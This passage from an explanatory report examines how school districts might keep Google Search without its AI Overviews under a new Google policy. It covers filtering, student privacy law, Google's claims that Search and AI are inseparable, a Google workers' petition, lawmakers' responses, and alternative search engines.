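If the student turns off Search Services History instead, Google still receives the search and may show an AI Overview, but it does not save the search to the student's account. Google may briefly use recent searches to improve results, and it still collects data that it does not link to the account. Previously saved searches remain until the student deletes them or they reach an automatic deletion date.

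| Arrangement | Google receives the search words | Google saves the search to the account | What Google loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension hides the summary | Yes | Yes | Clicks and follow-up questions in the summary |
| Filter blocks the background request | Yes | Yes | The same, and perhaps a record that the summary loaded |
| Student turns off history | Yes | No | A lasting record of the search in the student's account |

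Only the history setting changes what Google keeps under the student's name, and it leaves the AI summary on the page. A district that wants to limit what Google stores and remove the summaries has to change that setting and filter the summaries.

Blocking AI Mode probably protects more data than hiding AI Overviews, because a student may reveal much more in a long conversation with an AI than in a single search. Common Sense Media found that attaching a photo or file to a search automatically switches the student into AI Mode. A district should test whether its block stops the upload or only the page that shows the AI's response. Students may also be able to upload pictures through Google Lens, an image search tool.

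To keep students' search words from Google altogether, a district has to send students to a different search engine, which would then receive those words.

### What the filter company can see

A filter that decrypts traffic can read the results page of a Google search and its full address, including search terms such as "how to tell if you have depression." If the district has set it to decrypt other sites, it can also read what the student opens next, such as a page about medication or a forum post. The filter may record all this with the student's name, because schools often want to know who searched for what.

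If a district's filter already decrypts Google searches to look for signs of self-harm, adding a rule to block AI Overviews exposes little more student data. But if the district turns on decryption only to remove the summaries, the filter gains access to every search while Google still receives the same searches, so students have less privacy than before.

Districts can reduce the exposure by decrypting only `www.google.com`, the address that Search uses. Gmail and Google Docs use different addresses, so the filter would not need to open students' email or essays. Districts can also keep the filter's logs for less time, or turn off logging for this rule if the product allows it.

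An extension that only hides AI Overviews can run on the laptop without sending anything to its developer. But an extension with permission to read every website could collect far more than searches, and an update could change what it does. IT staff should check which sites an extension can read and whether it sends data elsewhere.

Los Angeles has not identified the tool it uses to remove the summaries, so parents cannot tell whether the change gave any company new access to their children's searches. It may not have if the district added a rule to a filter that already scanned those searches.

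### What the law requires

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) limits how schools disclose education records, which are records directly related to a student and maintained by a school or someone acting for it. Under Department of Education regulations, a district may share these records with a company without parents' consent if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do. The district must keep direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose the district shared them for.

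A filter log with students' names in it probably counts as an education record under FERPA. Google's history of a student's searches is harder to classify, because Google keeps it under consumer terms and not solely on the school's behalf. FERPA also generally lets filter companies use data for other purposes once they have removed everything that could identify a student, unless their contract forbids it.

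The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13, so it may protect only some of the students in a seventh-grade class. It applies to online services aimed at children and to companies that know they are collecting a child's data, and it normally requires a parent's consent. Under FTC guidance, a school can consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. Google wants to use Search data to develop new products, which is probably one reason it tells schools to ask parents for consent.

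The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and they must have a written security program and a written data retention policy. They also need separate consent before disclosing a child's data to another company, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The FTC does not consider AI training to qualify for that exception. It kept its existing guidance on school consent but did not add it to the rule.

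California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, passed in 2014, covers K-12 students of all ages. It bars companies from selling student information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles of students for purposes unrelated to school. But it applies to services that companies design and market for schools, and it exempts general-audience services even when students sign in with a school login. A school web filter falls under the act, while Google Search probably does not.

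Section 49073.1 of California's Education Code also requires district contracts with companies that handle student records to keep the records under the district's control, bar the company from using them for anything the contract does not allow, and explain how the company will protect them and report a breach. The company must certify that it will not keep the records after the contract ends. Los Angeles parents can request the filter contract under the state's public records law to see which of these protections cover their children's searches.

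## Can districts keep Google Search without AI once the new policy takes effect?

Districts can probably keep Google Search without AI summaries after the new policy takes effect if they turn Search on and filter the summaries out, as Los Angeles does now. Google's planned controls don't offer Search without the summaries, so these districts would depend on outside software that can fail whenever Google changes its page. They could also use Google's tutoring version of Search, leave Search off, or switch to another search engine.

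### Are Search and AI inseparable?

Chris Phillips of Google said that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated." He could have meant that Google uses AI to rank the links, that its servers write AI summaries as part of a search, or that the summaries belong on the page students see. The claim is true of ranking but much weaker for the summaries, the part districts object to.

Google has used AI to rank pages since at least 2015, when it introduced RankBrain, a machine-learning system that helps interpret unfamiliar searches. In 2019 it added a language model called BERT. When the seventh-grader searches for "why did the Roman Republic fall," systems like these help Google recognize that a page about "the end of the Republic" may answer the question. Removing them would probably make the results worse.

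Few people in this dispute seem to want a search engine with no AI at all. According to Ortutay and colleagues, many parents and teachers are asking for Google Search as it was in about 2024, when Google already used AI to rank results. The Los Angeles and New York bans cover generative AI, so a district can accept AI-ranked links and still refuse AI-written answers.

| Possible meaning of "integrated" | Evidence from the Web view | Evidence from tools that hide the summary | What remains unproved |
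|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps rank the links | None, because Google still ranks them | None, for the same reason | Whether Google could return good results without AI |
| Google writes a summary as part of the search | Google can return links without displaying a summary, and probably without writing one | None, because Google still writes it | Whether Google's servers skip the summary in the Web view |
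| The summary belongs on the student's page | Students can use a page of plain links | Students can use the ordinary page with the summary missing | Whether outside tools can keep removing it as Google changes the page |

Google's own results page is the best evidence that it could separate the summaries from Search. Xu and colleagues found that Google already answers most popular searches without an AI Overview. Google also plans to make its AI respond differently to students through Guided Learning, its tutoring feature for school accounts. Google can therefore already leave the summary out of some searches and treat school accounts differently from personal ones, and a switch for schools would need to do both at once.

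Outsiders can't tell how much work it would take to build a switch for turning off AI, or whether other parts of the results page now depend on the same AI models. Google may have good engineering reasons for not wanting to maintain another version, but that would mean a switch is expensive, not that it can't be built.

Google's position is also less clear than some coverage suggests. Ortutay and colleagues report that Google considers it impossible to remove AI from Search, but note that this isn't stated explicitly in the November 3 blog post. Phillips's phrase "deeply integrated" could describe either a technical limit or a business decision, and the evidence fits a business decision better.

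### Google's case for AI in school Search

Google's argument for AI in Search is stronger on educational grounds than on engineering grounds. Grabenstein reports that Google, responding to Common Sense Media's test, told PBS News that AI in Search helps young people learn and explore the world. The company added that its AI tools have protections beyond those already in Search, and that parents can turn Search off. Families therefore have to choose between Search with AI and no Search, as schools will under the new policy.

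Google also says it shares the worry that students use AI to "shortcut learning." Its answer is Guided Learning, which was already in the Gemini chatbot, where Google has tested it.

*Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) describes two trials, the larger of which took place in Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research lab, ran it with Fab AI and the country's education ministry. The eight-week trial followed 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools and compared the math scores of those who used Guided Learning with those of a control group. The Guided Learning group gained 0.258 standard deviations more. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

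That is a good result for eight weeks. Google DeepMind also expresses it as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which sounds far more dramatic. The conversion implies these students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so it shouldn't be applied to American schools without checking how much students there usually learn.

In the other trial, more than 300 University of Tokyo students spent half a day studying statistics. Those with standard online resources improved their test scores by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1 points. This comparison is closer to the choice schools face, because both groups could use online material. But the trial was short, the students were adults at a selective university, and Google had not published the full technical report when it briefed reporters.

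Google's researchers acknowledged that students who started with stronger math skills benefited most. A district hoping to help struggling students would want to know whether that also happens in its own classrooms.

Both trials tested a tutor that students used for studying, not AI Overviews, and neither compared Google Search with and without AI. They give schools a reason to consider Guided Learning, but they don't justify also taking search links away from a school that declines it.

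### The employees' petition

On November 19 the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA, a union for employees and contractors of Google and its parent company, published a petition called "Let Students Search." It asks Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search and keep the rest. More than 540 employees and contractors had signed, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026).

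The petition is addressed to Phillips, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of Search, Elizabeth Reid. It argues that the policy contradicts Google's mission of making the world's information universally accessible, and that educators should decide how to bring AI into their lessons. The union adds that if schools lose trust in Google and take their business elsewhere, the employees who build its education products could lose their jobs.

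The petition's signers also blame poor reporting for making Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI," in a passage quoted by Ortutay and colleagues. But they say Google employees should listen to people with concerns about their products, and they ask for a change to the policy itself.

The petition is good evidence of disagreement inside Google, though the signers are a small share of its staff. It is weaker evidence that a switch would be easy to build, because the published arguments concern access, trust and jobs, and Young doesn't report how many signers work on Search. One supporter, software engineer Rob Rose, works on Google's education team.

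### Why might Google tie Search to AI?

Google says it changed the controls because schools, researchers and policymakers asked for more say over AI. That explains why Gemini will be off by default, but not why schools can't turn off the AI in Search, a control many of them wanted. Common Sense Media had recommended in July that Google turn off AI search features by default for minors and give schools and families controls over them.

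Critics have offered other explanations, all conjecture. Kelly Gonez, the Los Angeles board member, suspects Google was responding to the two largest districts' bans. Parul Koul, the union's president, suggests a profit motive, saying decisions about classroom AI belong to educators and "not the executives who stand to profit from its expanded use." Members of Congress have suggested that Google may be using its power in search to strengthen its position in AI.

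The theory about market power fits Google's decision to tie AI to Search well. A district can do without a chatbot, but many teachers would struggle without a search engine, so the tie makes AI harder to refuse. The theory fits less well with Google's decision to stop leaving Gemini on by default. If Google only wanted to put AI in front of as many students as possible, it would have left Gemini on, as it had in many districts since August.

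A more ordinary explanation is also possible. A version of Search without AI would need its own testing and upkeep, and other customers might then ask for it too. This is also a guess, but it doesn't assume that Google is punishing anyone.

### Could lawmakers or courts change the policy?

Several lawmakers have also asked Google to let schools turn off AI and keep Search. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Pichai on November 9 that Google was putting schools in an "impossible position." Markey asked whether Google would offer that option and requested research on the features' safety and effects on students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026). Two days later, students, teachers and parents protested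 across the street from a Google office in Chicago.

On December 1, Representatives Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal led nearly 40 members of Congress in a letter asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google. Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026) quotes their request that the Justice Department examine whether Google "is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products." They also want the FTC to look for unfair or deceptive practices and violations of students' privacy. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) also covered the letter.

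The three representatives wrote separately to Pichai, asking him to let students use Search without AI. They also asked what data Google's education tools collect and how the company protects students from emotional dependence and poorer academic performance. The same day, New York City Council member Shekar Krishnan announced that he and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had written to Google and would hold an oversight hearing.

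A letter from members of Congress can't force either agency to investigate. If the Justice Department took up the case, the claim that Search and AI are inseparable would probably matter. Antitrust law restricts "tying," in which a company with power over one product makes customers take another with it. Courts often consider whether customers want the two separately. The filters used in Fairfax County and Los Angeles suggest that some schools want Search without the AI. Google could reply that an AI Overview is just a feature of Search, much as it compared the summaries to its knowledge panels in 2024.

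That argument could take years to settle, so districts shouldn't count on an antitrust case to help them by early 2027.

Parents from eight states also sued Google on December 1, seeking an order to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, according to Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). Even if they won, the order might not remove AI Overviews. Gemini models write the summaries, but Google classes Search as a service for the general public, separate from core education products such as Classroom. Much would depend on how the court defined an education product.

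Google could also change its mind. A spokesperson told the education news site EdSurge that the approach "isn't final" and that the company would keep listening to feedback, according to Young. Companies often say this, but Google reversed its August default for Gemini within three months, so it could plausibly add a switch before the policy takes effect. But as of December 1, Merod still reported no such option, so districts should plan without one.

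### Turn Search on and filter the summaries

This option changes the least for students. An administrator enables Search for student accounts, and the district's filter or extension removes the AI Overview. Nothing announced so far would stop current filtering methods from working, because they change the search request or the results page, while the new control determines whether a student gets a results page at all.

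The district would still have to maintain the filter, and administrators would now be formally enabling a product that includes generative AI. In a district with a moratorium, parents and board members may ask why, and staff will need to explain what the filter removes and what Google still generates. Students could also no longer search while signed out, so the district would have to rely on them to turn off their own search history.

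Google's position on filtering is also uncertain. Ortutay and colleagues' article on the Los Angeles block quotes the company on building products with educators, but not on whether it permits or objects to the block. Hunt's account of an open dialogue between Google and the district suggests that the company was not trying to shut the filter down in late November, but this does not amount to a promise to keep it working.

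Google could interfere with districts' filters because it controls the results page, the Chrome browser and the store that distributes Chrome extensions. Deliberate interference seems unlikely, because Google says schools should control AI in their classrooms, and defeating a school's filter would give its critics an example to cite. Accidental failure is a much greater risk. Google's page changes have repeatedly caused problems for filter companies, and Guided Learning will add another AI feature that a filter may not recognize.

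The Web view is probably the safest version of this option for a district that can accept a plainer page. Before turning Search on, a district would be wise to ask Google in writing whether its terms allow filtering and whether the Web view will remain available to school accounts.

### Use the Guided Learning version of Search

Guided Learning is an option for districts that accept generative AI but don't want it to do students' homework. It applies only when Google's systems detect a request for "certain types of homework help," as Google puts it in its post, quoted by Schwartz.

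Google's description doesn't make clear how many of a student's searches that covers. A pasted worksheet question looks like homework, but either a seventh-grader doing an assignment or an adult who has just watched a documentary might type "Why did the Roman Republic fall." If Google doesn't classify that search as a request for homework help, the seventh-grader may get an ordinary AI Overview that answers the question. A district should therefore test typical assignments before it chooses this version.

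The safety problems in Common Sense Media's test are also largely separate from homework. AI Overviews often failed to offer help when a search suggested a crisis, and step-by-step algebra tutoring doesn't fix that. Google may improve those responses too, but the tutoring feature may not include that improvement.

Google's pilot was due to start in late November, and a November 27 article by Ortutay and colleagues described the feature as not yet available. A district may therefore have to decide about Search before it can see results from similar schools. It could start with the filtered version and test Guided Learning in a few classes, if its rules allow AI.

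### Leave Search off

Districts will get this option by default. It is the simplest way to comply with an AI ban, and it leaves no summaries to filter.

Losing Google Search would be hard on older students. A tenth-grader researching the Roman Republic could use a library database or links their teacher has chosen, and might find better sources. But teachers would have to prepare more material, and students would get less practice at searching the web and judging what they find. Librarians could help in schools that have them.

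Young children lose less without Google Search because they often work from a short list of sites. If administrators can set the new control by grade band, as they can with existing controls, a district could leave Search off in elementary schools and turn it on, with a filter, for older students.

Turning off Search for student accounts may not block it on every device. Google's planned control applies to accounts, so a student who isn't signed in might still reach the public version, including its AI. A district that wants to keep students from using Google Search should test whether they can reach it signed out on its laptops and tablets and, if they can, block the site with its filter.

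### Switch to another search engine

Los Angeles Unified has said publicly that it could leave Google Search. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told the school board's AI committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight."

He is probably right about the setting, which administrators can change for every managed Chrome browser at once so that searches from the address bar go to another company. Students could still type Google's address, but also leaving Google's own Search control off would stop them from using Google Search through their school accounts.

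Choosing another search engine will take a district some time. Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, both introduced AI-written answers in 2023. DuckDuckGo has let users turn off its AI answers. These features change often, so a district needs to check the current version and find out whether it can turn off the AI for every student or has to rely on students to do it.

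A company's restrictions on its chatbot may not cover the AI answers on its search page. Districts that turned off Google's Gemini chatbot learned that this did not block AI answers in Google Search. Education Week reports that Microsoft gives students under 13 no access to Copilot and leaves it off by default for older students, but a district considering Bing still has to find out whether those restrictions also cover AI answers in search.

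The district should check privacy separately, because the new company, rather than Google, would receive students' searches. Some search engines get their links from a larger company, so the district should ask who else receives the searches. It should also ask whether the company saves searches, shows students personalized ads or uses their data to train AI, and whether children under 13 may use the service with the school's consent. A signed agreement that answers these questions is better than a general privacy policy that the company can rewrite.

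The district's safety tools have to work with the new search engine too. A filter that checks Google searches for signs of self-harm may need a different setting for Bing or DuckDuckGo. Staff should also test whether searches about suicide and eating disorders bring up crisis resources, and whether safe search blocks explicit images. A search engine without AI summaries could still be worse for students if it fails these tests.

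Like Los Angeles, New York and Chicago are looking at other search engines. Ortutay and colleagues report that some districts may drop Google's products entirely unless the company gives them a permanent way to avoid the AI. That would take much more work than changing search engines, because many schools use Chromebooks, Google Docs and Google Classroom every day. Replacing them would mean buying equipment, moving files and retraining teachers.

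Search is far easier to replace, which gives districts some bargaining power. Kelanic's threat is believable because Los Angeles could carry it out and still keep its Chromebooks. The district could also try another search engine in a few schools before Google's change takes effect, so teachers could compare the results while students still have access to both.
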